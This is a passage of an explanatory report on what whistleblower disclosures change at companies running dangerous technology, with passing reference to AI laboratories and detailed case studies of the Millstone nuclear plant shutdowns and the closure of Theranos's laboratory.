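# What whistleblower disclosures change inside companies that run dangerous technology

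## What counts as a disclosure, and what counts as a change

Whistleblowing is when an insider passes on information about wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who might do something about it. The insider might be an engineer at a nuclear plant, a technician in a medical laboratory or a researcher at an AI company, and the listener might be a manager, a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. In industries that run hazardous technology, employees often learn of a danger long before anyone outside does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, says that the leading AI laboratories hold the most complete information about what their models can do and what risks they carry.

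After a warning, some companies carry on as before, others face hearings or auditors, and a few have had to stop. It is usually easy to find out which of these happened, but harder to tell whether the warning caused it. Answering that question requires defining some terms.

### Disclosure, dissent and resignation

Most research on whistleblowing starts from a definition by the management scholars Near and Miceli. Their *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) defines it as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that may be able to act. In their account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to end the practice, so the result depends on persuading someone who has more power. The definition also covers people whose job is to report, such as internal auditors. Near and Miceli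 mention a Defense Department auditor who said his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported overcharging for aircraft parts.

"Illegitimate" is the loosest word in the definition. Near and Miceli use it for acts that members of the organisation, or society, do not accept as within the organisation's authority. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and the rule lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept it. The looseness is useful for hazardous technology, because a company can create a grave danger without breaking the law. In this report, a "disclosure" therefore occurs when an insider passes information about a danger or wrongdoing, legal or not, to someone who might act on it.

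Public dissent differs from disclosure. An employee who signs a petition against a contract that everyone already knows about expresses an opinion but discloses nothing new. Near and Miceli treat suggestions for improving things that an employee dislikes as a form of dissent distinct from whistleblowing. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, also separates whistleblowing from protest, either of which can happen inside or outside the organisation. A petition can be both a protest and a disclosure if it reveals that the contract exists.

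Resignation alone is not disclosure. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" (complaining) and "exit" (leaving). A safety engineer who quits and keeps quiet has used exit, and the public learns at most that someone left. If the engineer takes test results to a regulator a week later, that is a disclosure, because Near and Miceli's definition covers former members of an organization.

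An anonymous leak can count as a disclosure, depending on its content and recipient. A leaked photograph of an unreleased phone does not count. Near and Miceli include anonymous whistleblowers, and give the example of Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate scandal. Anonymity may make a report less credible, and whistleblowers can lose it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of thirty whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Only four had sought anonymity, and two of those four lost it.

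### Internal and external reports

Internal reports go to managers, a board or a company hotline, and external reports go to a regulator, a legislator, the press or an outside expert. Scholars before 1985 disagreed about whether internal reports were whistleblowing at all. Some counted only complaints that left the organisation, while others counted any complaint that went past the immediate supervisor, because they saw everyone outside the work group as a sort of public. Near and Miceli wanted researchers to study every type before ruling any out. With hazardous technology, there is a practical reason to count even a report to the immediate supervisor, who may be able to stop the work the same day.

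Often the same person reports internally first and then externally. De Maria describes Susan Ray, who reported inside a Canadian hospital that a nurse was dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients. When that had no effect, she went to the profession's regulator in Ontario, and her colleagues were angry with her. Near and Miceli cite earlier case studies by Alan Westin in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers saw themselves as loyal employees and reported externally only after they had been rebuffed and punished for reporting internally. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports were internal, while at least 83% of the last reports were external. So by the time a regulator hears of a danger, the company has often had the information for a while and has already decided how to respond.

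Laws against retaliation (dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other punishment for a disclosure) give the employee a claim against the employer, but do not by themselves make anyone deal with the danger. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates such claims under 25 statutes. Its *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements that every claim needs: the employee did something that the statute protects, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer took an action that would discourage a reasonable employee, and the protected activity led to that action. Reports of danger tend to fail at the first element. Federal law varies by sector, and each statute generally protects reports about listed kinds of misconduct, as the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* explains. The technology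 industry has no dedicated federal statute. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes some protections as adjuncts to a law with another main purpose, so they naturally cover reports that help enforce that law. California's general statute, reproduced in Justia's *2021 California Code*, requires reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, employees of AI companies objected to this focus on illegality because no rule yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Newer laws such as California's SB 53 now protect some AI staff. Some older laws also cover reports of danger. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it applies to federal employees,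 as *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes. Britain's *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* covers a worker's reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Even a danger clause may help little where experts disagree about the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a "substantial and specific" danger from AI could be hard to prove.

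### A scale of outcomes

People deciding whether to report wrongdoing care whether reporting will work. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents ranked effectiveness among their two most important factors, while about 40% ranked protection from retaliation that highly. "Working" can mean several things, so comparing the cases requires a common scale.

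| Outcome | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | The activity goes on as before, whatever the company says about it |
| Hearing | Legislators or officials question people on the record |
| Investigation or audit | Someone with access to the site or the documents checks the claim |
| Added oversight | The activity goes on under new inspections, audits, reporting duties or limits |
| Temporary halt | The risky activity stops and later resumes |
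| Permanent halt | The risky activity stops for good |

A single audit that ends with a report counts as an investigation, whereas a duty to admit auditors every quarter counts as added oversight. A case can lead to several of these outcomes in turn.

The scale measures changes to the activity, not what happened to people. Near and Miceli split the organisation's response into two decisions, whether to halt the practice and whether to punish the whistleblower, so a company can fix a fault and still fire the engineer who reported it. Beri and Baker describe their thirty cases as successful reports, yet between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Fines and executive departures also do not count unless the activity itself changed.

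A higher rank also does not always mean more safety. A plant that closes for two weeks and reopens unchanged counts as a halt, but a permanent inspector would probably have been better for its neighbours.

### The attribution problem

In an invented example, an engineer at a chemical plant gives a newspaper photographs of corroded pressure valves on 1 March. On 20 March a storage tank bursts and injures two workers. On 1 April the regulator orders the plant to close. The closure comes a month after the disclosure, and many people who retell the story will say that the engineer shut the plant.

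But the burst tank alone might have been enough to close the plant. Suppose that regulators close eight in ten plants after an accident of this kind. Then, once the tank had burst, the photographs can have raised the chance of closure by at most 20 percentage points, from 80% to 100%. Even so, the photographs might have closed the plant by June if there had been no accident. Or the accident may have brought the inspectors in and the photographs shown them which valves to open, turning a two-week closure into a two-year one. In that case the engineer had a large effect on how long the plant stayed closed, but not on whether it closed.

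Timing is the easiest evidence to get that a disclosure caused a change, but it is usually the weakest. If an employee discloses a valve fault and inspectors ask for the valve records before the tank bursts, the disclosure had already led to some action. A closure order issued after the burst shows little about the disclosure's effect, because the burst could have prompted it.

The regulator's stated reasons are better evidence. An order that lists corroded valves suggests that the photographs prompted it, while one that mentions only the tank suggests that the accident did. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, because an agency has to defend its orders on appeal and may cite the violation it can most easily prove rather than the one that alarmed it.

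Internal documents are the best evidence of why a company changed. Board minutes might show that directors discussed closing a plant because of a newspaper story about the disclosure, or that they had decided a year before the story to retire it because it lost money. Such documents mostly become public through lawsuits, subpoenas and further leaks, so they are often unavailable for disclosures that nobody fought over.

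### Six questions for every case

1. What was the evidence? A checkable claim is one that an outsider can confirm by inspection or from documents, against a written rule. "These valves are two years past their replacement date" is checkable. "Managers here don't care about safety" is not, even if it is true. The rule need not be a law. The California report gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be perfectly legal.
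2. Who received it? A supervisor, a regulator and a reporter can each do different things with the same document.
3. Could they stop the activity? The power to stop is the legal or practical ability to make the activity cease. A regulator or a court may have it, and so may a customer, the management or the staff whose work the activity needs. A newspaper lacks it and can only move someone who has it.
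4. What did stopping cost? Near and Miceli expected organisations to halt a practice more readily when they had an alternative to it and when inaction looked expensive, a line of thought that they later extended into a theory of effective whistleblowing. A company can drop a side project far more cheaply than its only product.
5. Did an accident come first? If so, the accident is a rival explanation for whatever followed, as at the invented plant.
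6. How long did the change last? Inspectors leave, and companies revive cancelled projects under other names. An outcome that looks strong after six months can be gone after five years.

### The choice of cases

The eight cases run from the Millstone nuclear plant in the 1990s to OpenAI in 2026. They were chosen because their outcomes range from no change to the closure of a laboratory, and because their records are good enough to reconstruct who knew what and when. They can show how a disclosure leads to a halt or where it stalls, but not how often either happens.

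Beri and Baker acknowledge a similar difficulty. Their sample leaves out reports that had no effect and wrongdoing that nobody reported, since such cases often stay private, and without them it is hard to say why some reports succeed and others fail. "Successful" is also a generous label for some of the thirty whistleblowers in the sample, such as David Lochridge, the OceanGate employee whose warnings did not stop the company's submersible from diving. The sample is also skewed towards famous cases, and Beri and Baker suspect that anonymous whistleblowers are more common than their 13% figure suggests, because a named person makes a better news story. To show how many reports never become famous, they note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers.

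The biggest gap in the public record is probably internal reports that worked. If an engineer tells a manager about a corroded valve and the manager replaces it, no hearing or lawsuit records it. Beri and Baker found a drift from internal to external reports in their data. The drift seems real, since they cite a study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips that found the same pattern without relying on famous cases. But an employee whose first internal report succeeds has no reason to go further and little chance of appearing on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the public record probably makes internal reporting look less effective than it is.

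Ignored warnings tend to become known when a disaster follows. Those about dangers that never materialised leave much less trace, so the ignored warnings on record will look more accurate than ignored warnings in general.

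## Millstone: reactors shut down after an engineer's complaint

The Millstone nuclear plant, on the Connecticut shore, had three reactors when George Galatis began working on Unit 1 in 1992. He was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the plant, and he soon noticed that the company was not refuelling the reactor in the way its safety documents described. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut down. Units 2 and 3 stayed shut for more than two years, and Unit 1 never ran again. No serious accident came before the shutdowns, which rules out one common alternative explanation for them. But Galatis's complaint may not be the only cause, because inspectors also found many unrelated faults and a national magazine put him on its cover.

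### Decay heat and the waiting time

Reactor fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat falls quickly at first and then more slowly. To refuel, operators lift fuel out of the reactor and lower it into the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water with its own cooling system. If the fuel gives off more heat than the system can remove, the water warms. If the pool boiled for long enough and nobody added water, the fuel would lose its coolant and shielding.

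The heat load depends on how much fuel goes into the pool and how long the operators wait before moving it. Every plant has a safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) explains that Unit 1's report covered two cases. Normally, operators would move about a third of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "abnormal" case, they would move the whole core after 250 hours, and cooling the pool would also require a second system that normally cools the reactor.

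By a common approximation for decay heat, a core of Unit 1's size still gives off roughly 7 megawatts 65 hours after shutdown, and a little under 5 megawatts after 250 hours. A third of the core, the normal load, gives off about 2 megawatts after 150 hours. Moving the whole core early could therefore put more than three times the normal heat into the pool. Galatis's figures were in the same range. He told Time for its March 1996 cover story, *Nuclear Warriors*, that the plant was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool analysed for 8 million.

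Unit 1 had been doing this for most of its life. The NRC listed ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991 in which operators began moving the full core before 250 hours had passed. In seven of them, they waited less than 150 hours. Time reported that Galatis found a case in the operators' logs in which they had waited 65 hours. Each day of waiting cost about $500,000 in replacement power.

The danger was real but smaller than some retellings suggest. The NRC found that the pool never exceeded its temperature limit and that the two cooling systems together always had enough capacity. But in most of these refuellings the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove, and operators had connected the two systems without an approved procedure. Holtec, a consultant hired by Northeast, warned that the water could reach 216°F if the pool lost its primary cooling.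 This is the "nice slow boil" in Time's article.

The complaint was also easy to check. Federal rules required a company to ask the NRC before departing from its safety analysis report, unless a written evaluation showed that the change raised no "unreviewed safety question". Northeast had no such evaluation for the early transfers. An inspector could compare the hours in the logs with those in the safety report without having to estimate how likely the pool was to boil.

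### Three years of internal reports

Galatis found the problem by accident in March 1992, while looking up the heat load for a replacement part. In June he wrote a memo calling the pool a licence violation. According to Time, the company did not act on it for three months, until he filed an internal notice of violation and a colleague, George Betancourt, wrote a memo supporting him. Betancourt had earlier warned him that if he reported the matter to the NRC, ["you're dogmeat"]([S8]).

 

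Over the next two years Northeast brought in a series of outside experts, and each eventually agreed with Galatis. The last was Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official, who spent four hours in December 1993 questioning Galatis about his motives. Partlow changed his mind after reading the technical reports. Time reported that he scolded the company for its slowness and suggested that it reward Galatis.

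Eric DeBarba, then vice president of nuclear engineering, saw the dispute as a matter of "legitimate professional differences of opinion". He thought the calculations were too conservative, that experience showed no problem, and that operators would have plenty of time to react if one developed. He also pointed to a 1977 NRC statement allowing full-core transfers when they were desirable for operations. The NRC later agreed with him about full-core transfers, but not about the waiting times.

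The internal reports did get some results. On 18 October 1993 Northeast formally told the NRC that the pool's cooling might have been inadequate during full-core transfers. But it described a hypothetical transfer that began at 150 hours, and left out the dates of at least seven actual transfers that had begun sooner. In April 1994 the NRC closed the matter with a "non-cited" violation. The NRC wrote in 1999 that it would have acted more severely had it known the extent of the practice and the company's "careless disregard" of the rules. Northeast also changed its next refuelling, in spring 1994, to move the fuel in stages.

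### The petition and the inspector general

Galatis went to the NRC himself in April 1994. He waited months, then sent a letter listing 16 problems. An NRC investigator discussed the charges with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called "inadvertent", according to Time.

The technical fix came before the publicity. In July 1995 an NRC inspector, Ken Jenison, told Northeast that he would oppose any attempt to solve the problem through internal paperwork. The company would need a licence amendment before it moved another full core. It applied for one on 28 July with Galatis's help, and the plan included the cooling improvements he had wanted for three years, as Time described.

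On 21 August he and We the People, a group that supports nuclear whistleblowers, petitioned the NRC to deny the new amendment and suspend Unit 1's licence. They filed under a rule that lets anyone ask the NRC to act against a licence holder. They alleged that Northeast had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments through false statements.

The NRC did neither. Its staff reviewed the design, held a public meeting and approved the amendment on 9 November, with new safeguards. Northeast began moving fuel the next morning. At that point the disclosure had led to more oversight but no halt.

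But the petition had also prompted an inquiry by the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency itself. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996), written for the commissioners by James Taylor, the NRC's executive director, describes what followed. On 5 December the acting inspector general, Leo Norton, said at a public meeting that Northeast might have violated its licence. Eight days later the NRC asked the company to explain, under oath, how it would make sure that Unit 1 followed its licence and safety report. Northeast had to answer before it could restart the reactor.

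### How each reactor stopped

Northeast itself switched off all three reactors. The dates and reasons below come mainly from Taylor (1997), in *Millstone Restart Review Process*.

| Reactor | Date stopped | Stated reason | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | 4 November 1995 | Planned refuelling | Closed permanently in July 1998 |
| Unit 2 | 20 February 1996 | Debris could have plugged valves in an emergency cooling system | NRC authorised restart in April 1999 |
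| Unit 3 | 30 March 1996 | Containment isolation valves did not meet NRC requirements | Restarted in 1998 |

In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its watch list as Category 2 plants, which may run but receive extra attention. In June it moved them to Category 3, for plants with weaknesses serious enough that they should stay shut until the company has shown substantial improvement. Northeast had begun the three outages separately, but from then on it needed the commissioners' authorisation to restart any of the reactors.

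### Conditions for restart

Two orders set out much of what Northeast had to do. In August 1996 the NRC required an independent contractor to check that the company had found and corrected the differences between the plant and its design documents. The NRC had to approve the contractor, whose reviewers could not own stock in Northeast. The contractor had to send its findings to the NRC and Northeast at the same time. The check took about 160,000 engineering-hours for Unit 3 alone, according to an NRC staff paper.

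The second order, in October, required Northeast to submit a plan before any restart for dealing with safety issues that its staff raised and for ensuring that they could raise them without fear of retaliation. Northeast also had to pay for an independent third party to oversee the plan. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) states that management had known about many of the cultural problems behind the order since August 1991, and that the agency had already issued three penalties since 1993 for discrimination against employees who raised concerns.

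Those penalties had evidently not been enough. An ordinary retaliation claim costs a company a settlement or a fine, but the October order made any income from the reactors depend on how Northeast treated its employees. Time reported that Northeast expected the shutdown to cost $75 million through June 1996 alone.

The fines were small by comparison. In December 1997 the NRC proposed $2.1 million, then its largest civil penalty, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Detroit Edison*. Nearly half was for failing to correct known problems. Northeast had admitted the violations discussed at a conference a year earlier, and it agreed to pay. The NRC issued a violation for the early fuel transfers themselves in May 1999, but no fine. Most of the violations were too old to penalise, and the agency took into account that the company had already kept its reactors off for about two years and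 replaced nearly all of its nuclear management. In September 1999 Northeast also pleaded guilty to environmental felonies, including falsifying monitoring records and illegally releasing hydrazine, a carcinogen, into Long Island Sound.

### What the NRC had tolerated

An NRC inspector had noted in a routine report that operators removed the full core ["to facilitate maintenance"], and Northeast had described the practice to NRC staff at a meeting in June 1988. The NRC therefore had little basis for claiming that the company had hidden the full-core transfers.

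On 30 November 1995 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, summarised the inspector general's findings for Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut. Regional staff had known about the transfers but said they hadn't known the transfers were inconsistent with the safety report. Headquarters staff had missed chances to evaluate them. The inspector general found no evidence of a conspiracy with the company. Jackson wrote that the NRC should have paid attention sooner, while Norton told Time that "the agency completely failed".

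Part of the explanation is that inspectors had seen other plants do the same thing. Sam Gejdenson, the local U.S. representative, complained to Jackson in January 1996 that they had often assumed from this that Millstone had permission. The inspector general had found that the inspectors received no briefings specific to Millstone.

Jackson ordered a review of all 110 US commercial reactors to find how many had moved fuel in violation of NRC standards, according to Time. She also asked her staff to re-examine the rule that lets companies change their plants without approval. In March 1996 the NRC sent other operators an information notice about the errors in Unit 1's safety report. Millstone's full-core transfers had broken the rules only by starting too early, and the NRC concluded in 1999 that routine full-core transfers deserved no enforcement action there or elsewhere. It still encouraged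 them as a way to reduce risk during shutdowns.

### How much of this was due to Galatis

Galatis probably prolonged the outage at Unit 1, and the evidence for this is strong. The reactor had already stopped for a planned refuelling. The inspector general acted after receiving his petition, and the NRC sent its December letter because of potential violations in the refuelling practices he had reported. Northeast then assigned 100 engineers to review the plant, and they found more than 5,000 items to address before restart, Time reported.

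The complaint is less directly connected to the shutdowns of Units 2 and 3, which were caused by problems with valves rather than fuel pools. But when Northeast analysed why Unit 1's safety report was wrong, it concluded that the other units might have similar problems. Taylor cited that analysis as one reason for the NRC's letters about Units 2 and 3 in March and April 1996. Managers had also become more cautious. On 20 December 1995 one of them warned colleagues by email to "expect no regulatory relief", even for practices they could justify technically. This caution may have made engineers quicker to declare equipment inoperable, although no NRC document establishes that it did.

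The press probably mattered less than local memory suggests. The Day's *Community bears nuclear risk, should be heard on easing regulations* credits local reporting with attracting Time, and Time with getting Washington's attention before the NRC shut the reactors. But by the date of Time's cover story, 4 March 1996, Units 1 and 2 were already off and all three reactors were on the watch list. The story could still have influenced the stricter June decision. Local newspapers could have had an effect earlier, since they covered the petition in August 1995 and members of Congress were asking about the plant's safety that autumn. But their coverage was largely a channel for Galatis's disclosure, so it is not much of a rival explanation.

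Faults elsewhere in the plant better explain why the reactors stayed off for years. The NRC had approved the fuel transfers by 9 November, so if the pool had been the only problem, Unit 1 would probably have restarted after an ordinary outage. An internal report had warned Northeast's chief executive about a "cultural problem" in 1991, and an earlier whistleblower, Paul Blanch, had reported faulty safety instruments at Unit 3. Neither warning led to a shutdown on this scale. Inspectors might have found the faults eventually, but they had worked at the site for years without doing so. Galatis's complaint probably led them to look closely when they did, but the length of the shutdown depended on the faults they found.

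Northeast concentrated on Unit 3 first and eventually retired Unit 1 on economic grounds, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The disclosure had made restarting Unit 1 more expensive, but the NRC never ordered the company to close the reactor permanently.

Galatis said that he would not come forward if he had the choice again. He told Time that after he went to the NRC, managers downgraded his performance evaluation and sent his personnel file to the company's lawyers. DeBarba said that he knew of no harassment. In March 1996 Galatis still worked for Northeast, but he believed his nuclear career was over and was thinking about divinity school.

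## Theranos: a laboratory closed after two employees reported it

Theranos, a company in Palo Alto, California, sold blood tests that it said it could run on a few drops from a fingertip. At its peak, investors valued it at $9 billion. Two employees who had joined straight from college, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, came to doubt the test results. Between them they told managers, a state health department, a newspaper and the federal regulator. As at Millstone, operations stopped under a regulator that controlled a licence. But Shultz and Cheung tried several routes, so what each one achieved can be compared.

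### The tests and their dangers

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, its president, oversaw the laboratory. The company began testing the public in late 2013, mainly through Walgreens drugstores around Phoenix, Arizona. By October 2015 it offered more than 240 tests, according to *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), the Wall Street Journal article that first exposed the company's problems. Only twelve types of test ever ran on Theranos's own device, the Edison, according to the appeal judge Nguyen (2025) in *USA v. Holmes*. The laboratory used other makers' machines for the rest.

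A former senior employee told Carreyrou that for about 60 tests the laboratory diluted small samples to make enough liquid for a conventional machine. Dilution lowers the concentration of the substance being measured, and three former employees said the concentration fell below the machines' approved range. The laboratory then has to multiply the reading to correct for the dilution, which also multiplies any error.

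Doctors use these numbers to make treatment decisions. For example, they set doses of blood thinners such as warfarin using prothrombin time, which measures how fast blood clots. A wrong result can lead to a dose that causes bleeding or one that fails to prevent a stroke. Nguyen describes a patient whose Theranos test came back positive for HIV. She took two more tests and learned that she didn't have it. A falsely normal result is harder to discover, because few people repeat a test after good news.

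### Proficiency testing

Laboratories usually buy instruments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has vetted. Theranos used the Edison only in its own laboratory, so it could start testing patients without FDA approval. That left most of the checking to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies laboratories.

CMS checks laboratories partly through proficiency testing. Several times a year, an accredited organisation sends each laboratory samples without disclosing their correct values. The laboratory tests them, reports its results, and passes if they are close to the average of similar laboratories. Passing is evidence about the accuracy of patients' results only if the laboratory treats both kinds of sample alike. Federal rules therefore require it to test proficiency samples "in the same manner as it tests patient specimens", using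 its routine methods.

In early 2014 Theranos split some of its proficiency samples, according to emails Carreyrou reviewed. Staff ran one half on Edisons and the other on conventional machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer marker, all of which the laboratory was routinely measuring on Edisons for patients. When an employee asked which results to report, Balwani replied that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". Former employees said he ordered them to report only the conventional results.

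This made the claim unusually easy to check. An inspector needed two records, one showing which machine tested patients' vitamin D samples and one showing which machine tested the proficiency samples. If the machines differed, the laboratory had probably broken the rule, whether or not the Edison was accurate. In the company's defence, Theranos's general counsel told Carreyrou that the Edison had no peer group to compare it with, that preservatives in the samples could throw it off, and that the company therefore used "alternative assessment procedures". That might justify testing the Edison differently, but not presenting another machine's results as evidence that the Edison was accurate. The Arizona Attorney General later complained that Theranos had advertised proficiency testing as routine proof of its reliability.

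Quality control is a separate check that the laboratory does itself. Before running patients' samples, staff measure a sample whose content they know and check the machine's result. Cheung did this job, and she testified that about one check in four failed. Staff did not run patients' samples that day on a machine that had failed, but she doubted that the machines that passed were much better. According to MassDevice, she also testified that Theranos threw out outlying data points to get tests through quality control and had no rules for choosing which ones.

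### Four routes

Shultz first raised his concerns inside the company, with colleagues, managers, a vice president, Holmes and a board member. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board. According to *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025), the younger Shultz later said that his team had tested themselves for syphilis, that more than 20% got false positives, and that Theranos declared the test valid anyway. That test may never have reached patients, because syphilis is not among the twelve tests that Theranos later listed as having run on the Edison.

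On 11 April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes to say that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. She forwarded the email to Balwani, who belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science, and Shultz resigned. Holmes and Balwani could have stopped using the Edison immediately, but the company's whole pitch to investors depended on it.

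Shultz had already contacted a regulator. In March 2014 someone using the name Colin Ramirez asked New York State's public health laboratory about Theranos's proficiency testing. An official there replied that the practice sounded like "a form of PT cheating" and would violate state and federal requirements. KQED later reported that the Journal had identified Shultz as the employee who went to New York officials. New York received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to CMS. No inspection is known to have followed for about 17 months.

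Both employees then talked to Carreyrou. His other main source was Adam Rosendorff, who had directed the laboratory until November 2014. Carreyrou told Michigan Public (2022) that he could not have broken the story without all three. Crediting only the two employees understates Rosendorff's contribution. Cheung, who had left in 2014, also wrote directly to CMS in September 2015.

| Route | When | What it produced |
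| --- | --- | --- |
| Shultz to managers and Holmes | Until April 2014 | A hostile reply, and testing went on |
| Shultz to New York State | March 2014 | A quick opinion that the practice was illegal, then a referral to CMS with no visible result for 17 months |
| Both to the Wall Street Journal | 2015 | An article in mid-October 2015, about three weeks after federal inspectors arrived |
| Cheung to CMS | September 2015 | Inspectors on site the same month, a finding of danger after four months and sanctions after ten |

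New York officials understood the problem fastest, but CMS controlled the laboratory's certificate. The Journal could not stop the tests, though its questions had some effect before it published anything. Carreyrou reported that while he was working on the article, Theranos removed a sentence from its website about needing "only a few drops of blood."

### Legal pressure

By May 2015 Balwani had named Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff to Holmes as the likely sources, and the company threatened them with lawsuits. According to Smith, Shultz told an audience in Dallas in 2025 that Theranos's lawyers had been waiting out of sight at his grandfather's house. They wanted him to sign documents taking back his claims, but he refused. Private investigators followed him, his legal fees came to nearly half a million dollars, and his parents told him they were willing to sell their house to pay them.

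Cheung has spoken less about how this affected her, but the threat did not stop her from writing to CMS. Theranos also pressured people outside the company. A lawyer threatened to sue the widow of a Theranos scientist after she spoke to the Journal, and Theranos visited some of the doctors and patients Carreyrou had interviewed and asked them to sign statements that he had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused. This pressure may have delayed the article or made it more cautious, but it did not silence the main sources.

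### The regulator's steps

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a laboratory in the United States needs a CMS certificate to test patients' samples. If CMS revokes it, the laboratory may not do any testing, even for free, and its owners may not own or operate any laboratory for at least two years.

CMS inspectors came to the laboratory in Newark, California, in September 2015. They finished the on-site work on 20 November and received the last important documents on 23 December, according to CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016). On 25 January 2016 CMS told Theranos that the laboratory had failed five major requirements, covering hematology (tests of blood cells and clotting), analytic systems, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff.

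The hematology failures posed "immediate jeopardy", which means that a laboratory's faults have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury or death (The Washington Post, *CMS*, 2016). The failures included problems with the prothrombin test (Dark Daily, 2016). According to the inspection report, 81 patients received hematology results without adequate quality control over six months (Groden, *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*, 2016).

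The same report showed that 29% of the Edison's quality checks in October 2014 fell outside the range that Theranos itself considered acceptable, and that one hormone test failed 87% of its checks in February 2015, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. A sound instrument fails only about 5% of checks when the limit is two standard deviations from the target, which is common. Cheung's "one in four" was close to what the inspectors found in the company's own records.

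Theranos had ten days to show that it had fixed the faults, and CMS extended the deadline to 12 February. Its response referred to missing exhibits and promised audits without explaining how they would be done. CMS also noted that the laboratory had begun testing patients for one hormone-related protein on 28 July 2014, although its director did not approve the validation report until 19 September 2015. On 18 March 2016, CMS rejected the submission and proposed sanctions.

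Theranos announced on 7 July that CMS was revoking the Newark laboratory's certificate, restricting its hematology testing, suspending Medicare and Medicaid payments for that testing, and fining the company. The fine was $10,000 a day from 12 July, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*.

### How testing stopped

After the July sanctions, Theranos stopped testing patients at Newark but kept serving customers from its Arizona laboratory, Healthcare Innovation's *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Diagnostics Company Theranos* reported. Theranos had said in its reply to the inspection that Arizona handled over 90% of its tests. In August the company gave notice of an appeal, Fortune (2016) reported. Under CMS's rules, an appeal postpones a revocation until after a hearing.

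But the revocation also threatened the Arizona laboratory, because the two-year ban applied to the owners as well as the site where inspectors had found the faults. Walgreens had ended its partnership in June 2016, and Theranos lost most of the places where it collected blood. Theranos closed its laboratories in late 2016. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years and CMS withdrew the revocation, so CMS's power to revoke the certificate worked mainly as a threat. The company dissolved in 2018.

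CMS's demands also covered results that patients already had. In February 2016 Theranos planned to void Edison results only from periods when the quality checks were very erratic, with a standard deviation above 30% of the average. CMS objected that the company had not explained how it chose those periods. In March Theranos voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015, some 50,000 to 60,000. Its new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, had concluded that any of them might have affected a patient. Holmes's lawyers later argued that the voiding should be kept out of her trial because it was a voluntary safety measure, but Nguyen upheld the finding that it was not voluntary.

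Theranos said the voided results were less than 1% of its total. House Democrats doubted the company had identified everyone affected, according to G2 Intelligence's *Democratic Committee Leaders and CMS Present Latest Challenges to Theranos*. The Democrats wrote on 30 June 2016, a week before the sanctions, so Congress had little part in the halt.

### The fraud convictions

The criminal case came later and was mostly about money. Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with deceiving investors about the technology, the company's finances and its partners, and with deceiving patients about the tests. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four investor counts and acquitted her on the patient counts it considered. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. Holmes received 135 months in prison and Balwani 155. An appeals court affirmed both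 convictions in February 2025 and again in an amended opinion that December.

Theranos had tested no patients for almost five years by the time of the first trial, so the convictions did not protect anyone from a wrong Theranos result, though they may deter other founders. Cheung's evidence helped both CMS and the prosecutors. CMS could act on failed quality checks without showing that anyone had lied, while the prosecutors had to prove intent.

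### Would a routine inspection have found the faults?

CMS called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey". Laboratories need recertification every two years, and inspectors had last come in 2013, so an inspection was due in late 2015 even without Cheung's complaint. Theranos described the visit as "scheduled", while Nguyen called it unannounced. Both could be true if the inspection was due but the company did not know the day.

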